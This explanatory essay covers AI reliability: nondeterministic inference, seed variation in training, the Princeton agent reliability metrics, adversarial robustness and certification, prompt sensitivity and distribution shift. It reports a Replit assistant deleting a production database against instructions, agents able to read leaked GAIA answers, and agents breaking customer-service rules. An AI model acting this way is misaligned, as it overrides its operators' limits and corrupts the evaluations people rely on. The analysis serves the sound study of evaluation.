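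A server saves time by processing requests from several users together in a batch, and its software splits the sums in whatever way is fastest for a batch of that size. The batch size changes with how busy the server is, so a user's answer can change too. Willison (2025) quotes the company's conclusion that this is the primary reason nearly all such services give varying answers, whatever type of chip they run on. When the company sent the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero, it got 80 different answers.

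The rounding differences are tiny and usually don't matter. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, a small difference can change which one ranks first, and every later token depends on that choice. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured this with 350 requests to a small open model. They first processed each request alone, then sent the requests again at six per second so that the server batched them. In most cases, hundreds of the 512 tokens matched before the first difference, but hardly any matched after it. In an essay, the change might only alter a phrase, but in an agent it might determine whether the agent issues a refund or asks for a booking number.

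Users may also get a different answer because the model has changed. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that providers may silently release a new version under the same name. Strictly speaking, the conditions are then no longer the same, but a user who sees only the answers can't tell a version change from random variation.

### What deterministic inference fixes

Running a trained model is called inference, and it is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes two changes needed to achieve this: using a fixed seed to remove the randomness from sampling, and making calculations give the same results regardless of what else is in the batch to remove numerical differences. Thinking Machines Lab wrote versions of the main operations that always add numbers in the same order. With these, all 1,000 answers were identical.

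Making a model's answers deterministic slows it down. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead at about 61.5% at first, and about 34% after the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, improved the method. Gond and colleagues found that a single user who needs a deterministic answer can slow down everybody else, because the whole batch has to use the slower operations. Their server produced 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests, but only about 415 when one of the 11 had to be deterministic.

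One system generates text by a fast method and then recalculates it in blocks of fixed size. If a token differs, the system returns to the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of the requests never need this correction, and the system checks only requests that ask for determinism.

Deterministic inference helps programmers reproduce a fault and auditors recreate an output, but it doesn't make the output correct. If the airline made agent B fully deterministic, it would succeed every time on about 90% of tasks and fail every time on the rest, just like agent A. Its outcome consistency would rise from 0.64 to 1, and its pass^8 from 43% to about 90%, although it would solve no more tasks on average. The airline could now find the failures. But determinism only guarantees the same result for identical inputs, and an agent that browses live websites or talks to customers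 rarely gets the same input twice.

### Variation between training runs

Training also involves chance, because a model's adjustable numbers usually start at random values and the training program shuffles the data. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) ran 186 experiments with models that classify images or forecast series such as traffic and weather. They trained the model in each experiment 100 times, changing only the random seed, for a total of 18,600 training runs.

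How much the results varied depended heavily on the model and on how long it trained. One small image model averaged 91.2% accuracy after 200 passes through the training data, and its best and worst versions were 1.2 percentage points apart. After ten passes, the average was 75.9% and the gap was 11 points. But for one forecasting model, the average error got worse between the first pass and the tenth, and the gap in error between the best and worst versions tripled.

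Forecasting models also produced more unusually bad versions than image models, an average of 2.8 per 100 against 1.0. An average and a standard deviation can hide such cases when results don't follow a bell curve. Coakley and Gundersen found that 71 of the 122 sets of results they tested did not follow one, although after correction for the number of tests the pattern was systematic only in forecasting. They conclude that average performance does not predict how much a model varies. Their results support this for image models, but in forecasting they found a moderate correlation of 0.42, with better models varying less.

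They call low variation "robustness", but since nothing disturbed the inputs, it is closer to the reliability of a training procedure. Each of the 100 finished models could still give perfectly repeatable answers, so a hospital that installs one can test that one and ignore the other 99. The variation becomes a problem if the supplier retrains the model every month by the same method and relies on the old test results, because it may eventually ship a bad version. Even steady overall accuracy would not rule this out. Coakley and Gundersen cite earlier experiments in which differences in hardware and software alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9%, but accuracy on a single class by up to 52.4%.

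### The agent reliability study

The most thorough attempt to measure reliability in AI agents is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University. They looked at how industries such as aviation and nuclear power assess their systems, and found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They use "reliability" to cover all four, which is broader than the engineering definition. In their view, nobody can apply that definition to agents yet, because an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, which makes it unclear what counts as a failure, and may meet web pages, tools and instructions that no designer listed in advance. They present their twelve metrics as a first measurable step towards the formal guarantees that safety standards require, not as a substitute for them.

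| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks |
| | Choice of actions | 1 − average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| | Order of actions | 1 − average share of changes needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into another's |
| | Resources | e⁻ᵛ, where v is the average of standard deviation ÷ mean for costs such as time and money |
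| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with tool failures ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats and tool interfaces ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and success rate |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
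| | Brier score | 1 − average squared gap between confidence and result (1 or 0) |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 − average severity in tasks with a broken rule |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average.

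The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the study used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Every agent attempted each task five times. The temperature was zero except for reasoning models, which don't let users set it, so some of the variation in their results may come from ordinary sampling.

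All the agents had low outcome consistency. They often failed tasks they had solved on another attempt, so pass@k was much higher than pass^k. They tended to choose the same types of action in each run but in a different order. Costs also varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of solving a problem. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their reliability improved more slowly than their accuracy.

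To test robustness to paraphrase, Rabanser and colleagues had a language model rewrite each instruction five times in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Most of the leading models were robust to this on τ-bench, but several lost much of their accuracy on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead to a completely different web search. Changed data formats and tool failures hardly affected most models.

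Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical faults better than reworded tasks. This may be because the fault test was mild. It starts a fault in 20% of tool calls, but in the published pseudocode the test software then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three retries fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%, of cases, so only about 2% of calls reach the agent as failures, whereas the rewording affected every task.

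In the test of predictability, each agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, most of all in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination, the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. It remained low even on τ-bench. For most models, keeping only high-confidence answers worked no better than keeping answers at random.

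The newest models were also safer. They broke fewer rules, such as the duty to verify a customer's identity, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. However, the judge was a language model, and the sample was small, with 26 tasks run five times each. By the 3/n rule, even no violations in those 130 runs would only rule out violation rates above about 2.3%. The real bound is weaker because the runs repeat the same tasks.

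### Did reliability lag behind accuracy?

The study's main conclusion is that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. The team had already reached this conclusion in February 2026, when AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper* presented a first version with 14 models. That version's formula mistakenly gave an outcome consistency of 0 to every task whose five runs did not all end the same way, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored no better than a coin toss. The corrected formula gives that agent 0.36.

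Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, also describes leaks in the GAIA test. Agents could find the correct answers in a file in their working folder or on websites that host copies of the benchmark, and they could identify the benchmark from some file paths. An agent that looks up the answers will seem accurate and consistent. The team fixed these leaks before the final version, added newer models and came to the same conclusion. On GAIA, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

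In late November 2026 the dashboard still listed the same 15 agents, none newer than May, so the finding doesn't cover anything released since. Its figures also support a more favourable reading. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87, but the two scales are not comparable, because an agent that always fails can get a high consistency score. The least accurate agent has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while one with 71.1% accuracy has 0.71. Ranking the agents by accuracy and by reliability gives similar orders, with a rank correlation of about 0.88. Part of this correlation is built in, since an overconfident agent with low accuracy gets a poor Brier score, but the more capable agents in this group were still mostly the more reliable ones.

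Consistency also depends on the type of task. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other. A single score for a model doesn't show that difference, and a company would have to test the model on its own tasks to know which figure is closer to the consistency it will get.

### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

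Two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as agents A and B do, so developers who work only on accuracy may not make their models reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, but they consider this irrelevant to current models, which are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

The argument is stronger than they allow, because the difference shrinks well before accuracy reaches 100%. If both agents succeeded 99% of the time, their chances of eight successes in a row would be 99% and 92%, instead of 90% and 43%. But the difference shrinks slowly when the number of attempts is large. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right completes a task of 100 independent steps only 37% of the time. People also tend to give more capable agents longer and harder tasks, and often stop checking their work. Aviation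 regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A benchmark with a few hundred tasks cannot show that an agent's failure rate is close to that low.

### Is consistency always desirable?

A brainstorming tool that produces the same ten ideas every time is not much use. *Stochastic CHAOS* claims in its full title that deterministic inference "kills". Rabanser and colleagues agree that consistency can be a drawback in open-ended work, and their framework lets users leave out any metric that conflicts with their goals.

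Treating consistency as unsuitable for creative work may go too far. Outcome consistency depends on whether each run succeeds, so a brainstorming tool that offers ten good but different ideas every time has an outcome consistency of 1. Requiring identical wording does penalise variety even when the result is good, as do the two metrics that compare an agent's actions. Outcome consistency is harder to use in creative work because somebody has to define success before anyone can count it.

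Varied outcomes can also be useful if a good result is easy to recognise. A mathematician with a proof-checking program can run agent B eight times on a problem and will almost certainly get at least one valid proof, whereas running agent A again after a failure wastes money.

### Better scores and reliable use

Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could optimise for the metrics without fixing the underlying faults, and that companies could use good scores to justify releasing an agent too early. For example, a developer could switch on deterministic inference for the test, report near-perfect outcome consistency, and then switch it off in the commercial service because it is too slow.

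In one well-known incident, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it. Rabanser and colleagues say systematic testing could have identified this weakness before release. That is plausible, but they didn't test the system, and it is much easier to choose the right test after an accident. If an agent deletes a database once in 5,000 sessions, five runs per task will almost certainly miss it.

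Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies act on reliability scores by requiring minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to real use, with stricter requirements where no person checks the output. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful to a programmer who reviews its suggestions, but unacceptable if it works alone.

A system may need retesting even when the model hasn't changed. Pan and colleagues point out that a change to its instructions, tools or source documents may also invalidate earlier results. Testing the model alone isn't enough either. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated repair procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single component appears to have failed. Repeated runs wouldn't reveal the problem, since the assistant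 could retrieve the same outdated page every time.

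## Robustness to disturbed inputs

Whether a model is robust depends on the disturbance and on how much loss of performance its users tolerate. Suppose the hospital model keeps its sensitivity of 80% when nurses misspell drug names, but drops to 60% when a blood result is missing. If the hospital tolerates a loss of five percentage points, the model is robust to misspellings but not to missing results. If it tolerates 25 points, the model is robust to both.

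Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, call these two parts "robustness to what" and "robustness of what". They start from the common idea that small changes in the input should cause only small changes in the output, and point out how much it leaves open, such as which changes are small and which outputs matter. A definition that fills the gaps is:

a model is robust to a set of disturbances D, with tolerance t, if performance on inputs disturbed by D ≥ performance on undisturbed inputs − t

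The disturbances must also leave the correct answer unchanged. If a patient's blood pressure falls from 120 to 70, for example, the risk score should change. Ordinary performance matters too, because a model that never flags anyone performs no worse under any disturbance and so counts as perfectly robust. Tamponi and colleagues therefore assume that developers have established how well a system works under standard conditions before anyone tests its robustness.

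### Accidents and attacks

Some disturbances are accidental, such as camera noise, typing errors, a paraphrased question or a changed file format. Others come from an adversary, who looks for the change that does the most damage. An adversarial example is an input altered, often only slightly, to make a model give the wrong answer. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, gives the well-known example of a model that classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign because of a small sticker on it. Attackers who can see inside a model can calculate which changes affect its output most, and those who can't may still learn a lot by sending inputs and comparing the answers.

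Not every system needs protection from both. In an example that Tamponi and colleagues take from earlier work, attacks are a serious concern for self-driving cars but may not matter to an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus.

For accidents, the natural measure is average performance over the disturbances, weighted by how often each occurs. For attacks, the relevant measure is the worst-case loss within a bound:

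worst-case loss = average over inputs x of max L(f(x + δ), y), where the maximum is over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the model, y is the correct answer, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest size allowed. If the loss L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the formula gives the share of inputs on which at least one allowed change causes an error.

The two measures can differ widely, as average accuracy and pass^8 did for the airline's agent B. If a model gets 95% of disturbed photos right and its errors are independent, it gets all 20 disturbed versions of a photo right for only about 36% of photos.

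Measuring the worst case is also harder. A tester can try known attacks, but if they all fail, that doesn't prove that no harmful change exists. *RRISE* (2026) notes that defences backed only by such experiments remain vulnerable to attacks adapted to them, so some researchers want a mathematical guarantee.

### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into one whose answer provably stays the same under any small enough change. Others had proposed the technique before, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, were the first to work out exactly how large a change it can withstand. For images, it works as follows:

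1. Train a classifier on pictures with random noise added to every colour value. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. To classify a new picture, make many noisy copies, run the classifier on each, and return the most common answer.
3. From the votes, calculate a lower bound p on the share of all possible noisy copies that would get this answer. If p is not above one half, give no guarantee.
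4. Calculate the certified radius, R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it.

The guarantee works because a change to the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the winning answer can't lose many votes. After a change of size r, its share is still at least

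Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r ÷ σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. This is above one half, and the answer therefore still wins, as long as r is smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the answer "stop sign". The true share is then at least 88%, with 95% confidence, so

R = 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.88) = 0.5 × 1.175 ≈ 0.59

The size of a change here is its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values. Within a radius of 0.59, an attacker could change about 22,000 of them by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store.

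Adding more noise doesn't always help. If σ were 1 and the vote for "stop sign" fell to 700, the lower bound would be about 67% and the radius only 0.44. An answer certified as stable can still be wrong, so certified accuracy counts only the pictures that a model classifies correctly and with a large enough radius. Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a large collection of photos.

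### Image benchmarks since 2019

Early work on robustness focused mainly on image classifiers. Researchers added noise, blur or artificial weather to photos, or attacked the models directly, and compared the results on shared benchmarks. Tamponi and colleagues still list RobustBench, which standardises the comparison of models under attack, as a useful tool. However, they warn that benchmarks can become obsolete within months and that a good result applies only to the kind of robustness tested.

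Recent work on certification still uses the old image collections, and much of it tries to reduce the computation required. According to *RRISE*, the 2019 method used up to 100,000 noisy copies per picture and more than 1,500 hours of GPU time for 50,000 pictures. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the votes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates how noise passes through a simplified version of the network, which makes certification nearly ten times faster and raises certified accuracy. Its comparison with older methods shows that training on noisy pictures is important. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, a 2020 method certified 69.8% of pictures at the smallest radius listed with noisy training and 10.2% without it, which is about the same as guessing.

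### Changes outside the certificate

A certificate doesn't cover changes larger than its radius, and many harmless-looking changes are larger. Making the whole picture brighter by 1% of the colour scale is a change of size 3.9, more than six times the radius of 0.59 in the example. A sticker that turns a black square of 20 by 20 pixels white is a change of size 35, so that certificate would not cover an attack that puts such a sticker on a stop sign.

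How the change is measured also matters. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) points out that an L2 certificate doesn't prove protection against attacks that limit only the largest change to any single value. Such an attack could change each of the 150,528 values by 0.01, which again gives an L2 change of 3.9.

The number of changed letters is a poor measure of how much rewording changes a sentence's meaning. "The patient has a fever" and "The patient has no fever" differ by only a few letters, while two sentences with the same meaning may not share a single word. A certificate of robustness to small changes in pixel values therefore does not protect against paraphrases.

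### Can a model be robust on every input?

Hornischer proves that one strict form of robustness can make a classifier useless. Suppose that whenever a model classifies an image of a handwritten digit as a 2, it must also classify every image within a distance of 0.1 as a 2. A 2 can be changed into a 7 in steps smaller than 0.1. If the model classifies the first image as a 2, it must classify the next one as a 2 as well, and so on until it classifies a clear 7 as a 2. If small steps connect all realistic images, a model that meets the requirement must classify either all of them as 2s or none of them.

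The main theorem doesn't need this assumption about images or any particular definition of robustness. It has four premises:

- **Factivity:** if a model shows a behaviour robustly, it shows that behaviour.
- **Robustness:** every trustworthy behaviour is robust.
- **Countermodels:** if a trustworthy behaviour is absent on some input, there is an input on which it is robustly absent.
- **Moore-closure:** if a behaviour is trustworthy, so is the combined behaviour of either showing it or robustly not showing it. A model with this combined behaviour can't be tricked into the original one by a small change.

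Suppose that reading an image as a 2 is trustworthy, but the model doesn't read some borderline image as a 2 and would after a tiny change. The combined behaviour is absent on that image. The combined behaviour is also trustworthy by Moore-closure, so Countermodels implies that it is robustly absent on some image. There, the model robustly doesn't read a 2. But by Factivity the combined behaviour is absent there too, so the model doesn't robustly avoid reading a 2, which is a contradiction. Hence no such borderline image exists. Robustness rules out borderline images on the other side, which the model reads as a 2 but wouldn't after a tiny change. A trustworthy behaviour therefore has no boundary between the inputs that trigger it and similar inputs that don't.

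The proof is valid, but the Robustness premise is too strong if it applies to every input. Suppose a thermometer signals a fever at 38.0 °C. At 38.00, a change of 0.01 degrees can switch off the signal, and nobody would call the thermometer untrustworthy for that reason. The correct answer changes at that boundary, so a thermometer that kept the same signal across it would be wrong. There are still good reasons to want something like the premise. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that a high share of correct outputs isn't enough for trust, because a model may rely on the wrong features, and that users must be in a position to know that its outputs are correct.

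There seems to be no published reply to the theorem yet, but Hornischer discusses two weaker definitions that avoid it by giving up Countermodels. One requires only that each input has some safe distance, however small. This is too weak, because typical neural network classifiers would count as robust regardless of how they were trained. The other requires the model to behave the same way on most nearby inputs, with closer ones counting for more, and Hornischer considers it a promising start.

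Engineers already avoid the problem by measuring certified accuracy, the number of inputs with a large enough radius, instead of requiring every input to have one. A model can also answer "unclear" near a boundary. The theorem would still apply because the model would still have boundaries, but a small change to a 2 could then change the answer only to "unclear", not to 7.

### How much wording matters to language models

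Language models can give different answers when the same question is worded or formatted differently. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier studies, including one from 2024 in which changes to separators, capital letters and spacing moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In another study, the best and worst wordings for Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model, were 45 points apart. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that changing the character between the examples in a prompt could shift accuracy by 30 points.

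Part of the measured sensitivity to prompt wording came from faulty scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Common automatic scoring methods compare the probabilities a model gives to the answer options, or look for an answer in a fixed format, and can mark a correct answer as wrong. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether each answer was correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The ranking of the open models also became much more stable.

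Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. Their check with human judges supports this for average accuracy but not for individual answers. For 27% of the questions, the answers were right with some prompt templates and wrong with others, and the share rose to 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Gains and losses can cancel out in the average, but someone who asks a question in only one way can still get a wrong answer because of the wording.

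Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, directly measured the gains and losses from rewording a problem. They tested eight open models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with about 20 rewordings per problem, and set the temperature to zero to remove ordinary sampling noise. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4% of a set of school maths problems in their original wording. It solved 99.2% in at least one wording, but only 38.2% in every wording.

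The 38.2% is a worst-case figure and doesn't mean that Phi-4 usually fails reworded problems. With 20 rewordings per problem, an independent chance of about 4% of failing each one would produce a similar drop. Thakur and colleagues also found that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain, but a model that starts at 93.4% can gain at most 6.6 points. Language models wrote and checked the rewordings and judged the answers, and nobody compared the results with human judgement. When different models filled these roles, the average share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%.

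Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, included two commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. They disturbed the questions in four ways and recorded the largest drop in accuracy for each. The table shows the average drop over six multiple-choice benchmarks, in percentage points:

| Model | Typing and spacing errors | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
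|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typing errors made every model perform worse, and the commercial models did not clearly handle them better. Paraphrases did little harm except to GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suggest that this may be because a language model wrote the paraphrases, which could have made the questions more standard and therefore easier. A single type of disturbance changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, so a small lead on a leaderboard may depend on the format of the questions.

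They also divided the variation in each model's results into two parts. If p is the share of versions of a question that the model gets right, and a is its average accuracy, then

share of variation due to wording = average of p(1 − p) ÷ a(1 − a)

Wording accounted for roughly half of the variation in results for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Even an accurate model can have a high share. If a model always gets the same 90% of questions right and gets the other 10% right half the time, its accuracy is 95%, yet wording accounts for 53% of its variation. The figures are upper bounds because each version ran only once, so some of the variation attributed to wording may be random.

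Reasoning step by step helps a little. It reduced the average number of points Claude lost to typing errors, missing words and extra spaces from 2.8 to 2.4. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o solved 90% of 100 maths problems with step-by-step reasoning, but only 70% when some letters were swapped. These results don't cover the newest models, and GPT-5, which used minimal reasoning, might have done better with more.

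Some behaviour is less sensitive. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on 262 dilemmas, such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour painting out of the rain first. Paraphrasing the dilemmas caused no statistically reliable change in how often the models put the living subject first.

### Choosing disturbances to suit the context

Tamponi and colleagues argue that the choice of disturbances should depend on the use case, the data and the type of model. They compare two studies of medical image classifiers. One, on kidney cancer, used six kinds of attack at three strengths and recorded how often they succeeded. The other, on tuberculosis, trained a model on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. The studies used similar networks, and both measured how well the model separated the two groups of patients before and after the disturbance.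 However, passing one study's test would be little evidence about the other problem.

The comparison shows that "robust" can mean very different things, but not that context determined the choice of tests. The kidney cancer model also had training and test data from different sources, and a hospital using the tuberculosis model might worry about manipulated images. The researchers may have been interested in different questions. A provider could also cite "context" to justify leaving out the test its system would fail.

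To limit such arbitrary choices, Tamponi and colleagues propose layered standards. General standards would define shared terms and principles, and standards for each field would list the disturbances to consider, their causes and possible remedies. The European standards organisations would maintain a public repository of tests and benchmarks, and providers could suggest new ones without waiting for a formal revision. The proposal would make it harder to overlook a known disturbance, but somebody would still have to set the thresholds, and keeping the lists up to date for every field would take a lot of work.

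### Auditing a claim of robustness

An auditor has to decide whether the evidence supports a provider's claim. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) sets out 44 requirements for such audits. Like any testable requirement, the claim must state a property, conditions and a threshold. It must also identify the system or component it covers. The scope should include likely failures, with reasons for anything left out. For the hospital, the provider might claim that the current version flags at least 75% of deteriorating patients when each record contains one misspelled drug name. The scope could exclude missing blood results if the admissions software rejects records without them.

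Auditors testing a model's robustness should state how much access they had, since someone who can only send inputs and read outputs can't check the training data or the model's internal calculations. They should also record whether greater robustness reduced other properties, such as accuracy or privacy, and repeat the assessment when the data, users, attacks or model change.

Owotogbe and colleagues derived 43 of the requirements from 74 studies and asked researchers and practitioners to rate them. Respondents agreed in 81% of the 5,504 ratings. But only 8% of those invited responded, and it is hard to disagree with a requirement such as checking test data for errors. Nobody has yet tried the full set in real audits.

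The remaining requirement, which came from two respondents' comments, concerns parts of a system that other companies control. If the hospital's software sends drug names to an outside service for spelling correction, a change to that service could make the model less robust even if the hospital changes nothing. An auditor who can't inspect the service should say how this limits the conclusion.

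## Distribution shift

When a second hospital used the risk model, only about one alarm in seven was genuine, because fewer of its patients deteriorated. Patients in a new place can also differ in other ways, or similar patients may have different outcomes. To see exactly what has changed, let x be a patient's record and y the outcome. Their joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

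p(x) is how often each kind of record occurs, p(y) is how common each outcome is, and the vertical bar means "given". So p(y | x) is the chance of each outcome for patients with a particular record.

### Four kinds of shift

With p for the old distribution and q for the new one, *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists four kinds of shift:

- Covariate shift: p(x) p(y | x) → q(x) p(y | x). The inputs change, but each input keeps the same chance of each outcome. In an example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a model learns to tell cats from dogs in photos and then has to do it in cartoons.
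- Label shift: p(y) p(x | y) → q(y) p(x | y). An illness becomes rarer, but the people who have it show the same symptoms as before.
- Concept shift: p(x) p(y | x) → p(x) q(y | x). A new drug halves the risk for patients with the same record.
- Subgroup shift: Σ αᵢ pᵢ(x, y) → Σ βᵢ pᵢ(x, y). Each group stays the same, but its share of the total changes from αᵢ to βᵢ. If a model is right for 95% of patients under 65 and 75% of older ones, its accuracy falls from 91% to 81% when the share of older patients rises from 20% to 70%.

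The kinds of distribution shift overlap. Label shift also changes p(y | x), as the table of shifts in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) shows. When pneumonia becomes rarer, the same cough is more likely to have a harmless cause. Subgroup shift is a covariate shift if the record shows which group a patient belongs to. Otherwise, the probability of a diagnosis given the same record changes, and the shift looks like concept shift.

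### The same test in two clinics

Label shift, which caused the second hospital's false alarms, can make a good test nearly useless. Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and two clinics each use it on 1,000 people.

| | Clinic with 20% ill | Clinic with 2% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people with an alarm | 180 of 200 | 18 of 20 |
| Healthy people with an alarm | 80 of 800 | 98 of 980 |
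| Share of alarms that are right | 180 ÷ 260 = 69% | 18 ÷ 116 = 16% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The general formula, where prevalence is the share of people who are ill, is

share of alarms that are right = sensitivity × prevalence ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The model has the same sensitivity, specificity and accuracy in both clinics. A provider who declares only these three figures does not warn the second clinic that five in six alarms will be false. The model would need a specificity of about 99.2% for 69% of its alarms there to be correct.

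The calculation assumes that ill people look the same in both clinics. If the second clinic sees people earlier, when their symptoms are milder, sensitivity will probably fall too.

### What unlabelled data can reveal

A clinic sees new records at once but may wait months to learn the outcomes. If only the prevalence has changed, the records are enough to estimate it. The test raises an alarm for 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy ones, so

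share of people with an alarm = 0.1 + 0.8 × prevalence

If 11.6% of people trigger an alarm, the clinic can work out that 2% are ill without diagnosing anyone. This works only if sensitivity and specificity are still 90%, because the alarm rate would also be 11.6% if 10% of people were ill and sensitivity had dropped to 26%.

A more general check is to mix old and new records and train a classifier to tell them apart. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, turn the errors of the best such classifier into a measure of how far the two sets differ:

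divergence = 2 × (1 − share of old records it takes for new − share of new records it takes for old)

Random guessing gives a value of 0 and perfect separation gives 2. A classifier that misclassifies 20% of the old records and 30% of the new ones gives 1.

A high divergence doesn't prove that the model performs worse, because the classifier may have detected a new date format that the model doesn't use. The model can also be unsafe when divergence is low, because the classifier isn't given outcomes and so can't detect when a new drug has changed them.

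### A bound on the error in new conditions

Ben-David and colleagues use a version of this divergence to limit how badly a model can do in a new place. They call the old conditions the source, S, and the new ones the target, T. For every model h in a family of models,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d(S, T) + s + λ

The source error comes from an ordinary labelled test set.

The divergence d(S, T) measures how differently the models in the family can behave on source and target inputs. Any two models disagree at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs, and the divergence is twice the largest difference between these rates for any pair. Computing it requires no labels, because we can tell whether two models disagree without knowing which is right.

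The term s accounts for sampling error in the estimated divergence. It is 4√([2V ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)] ÷ m), where m is the number of unlabelled records from each place, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and V, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the family is. For a simple linear rule based on nine measurements, V is 10. With 10,000 records from each place and δ at 5%, s is 0.57, so this term alone adds 57 percentage points to the bound on the error. With a million records, s falls to 0.07. Neural networks are far more flexible, so for them the bound is more useful for showing what the error depends on than for calculating it.

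The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single model in the family can achieve:

λ = the smallest possible value of (source error + target error)

The proof shows why the bound includes the lowest combined error. Let h* be the model that achieves it. If h is wrong on a target case, then either h* is wrong too or the two models disagree. On source inputs, their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their source errors, and moving to the target raises that rate by at most ½ d(S, T). Adding h*'s target error to these terms gives the bound.

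λ includes a target error, so calculating it requires target labels. If the same records arrive as before but every correct answer has reversed, the divergence is 0, yet a model that was wrong 10% of the time is now wrong 90% of the time. Every model's source and target errors then add up to 1, so λ is 1 and the bound permits any error. Nobody could detect the reversal from the unlabelled records, because they are the same as before.

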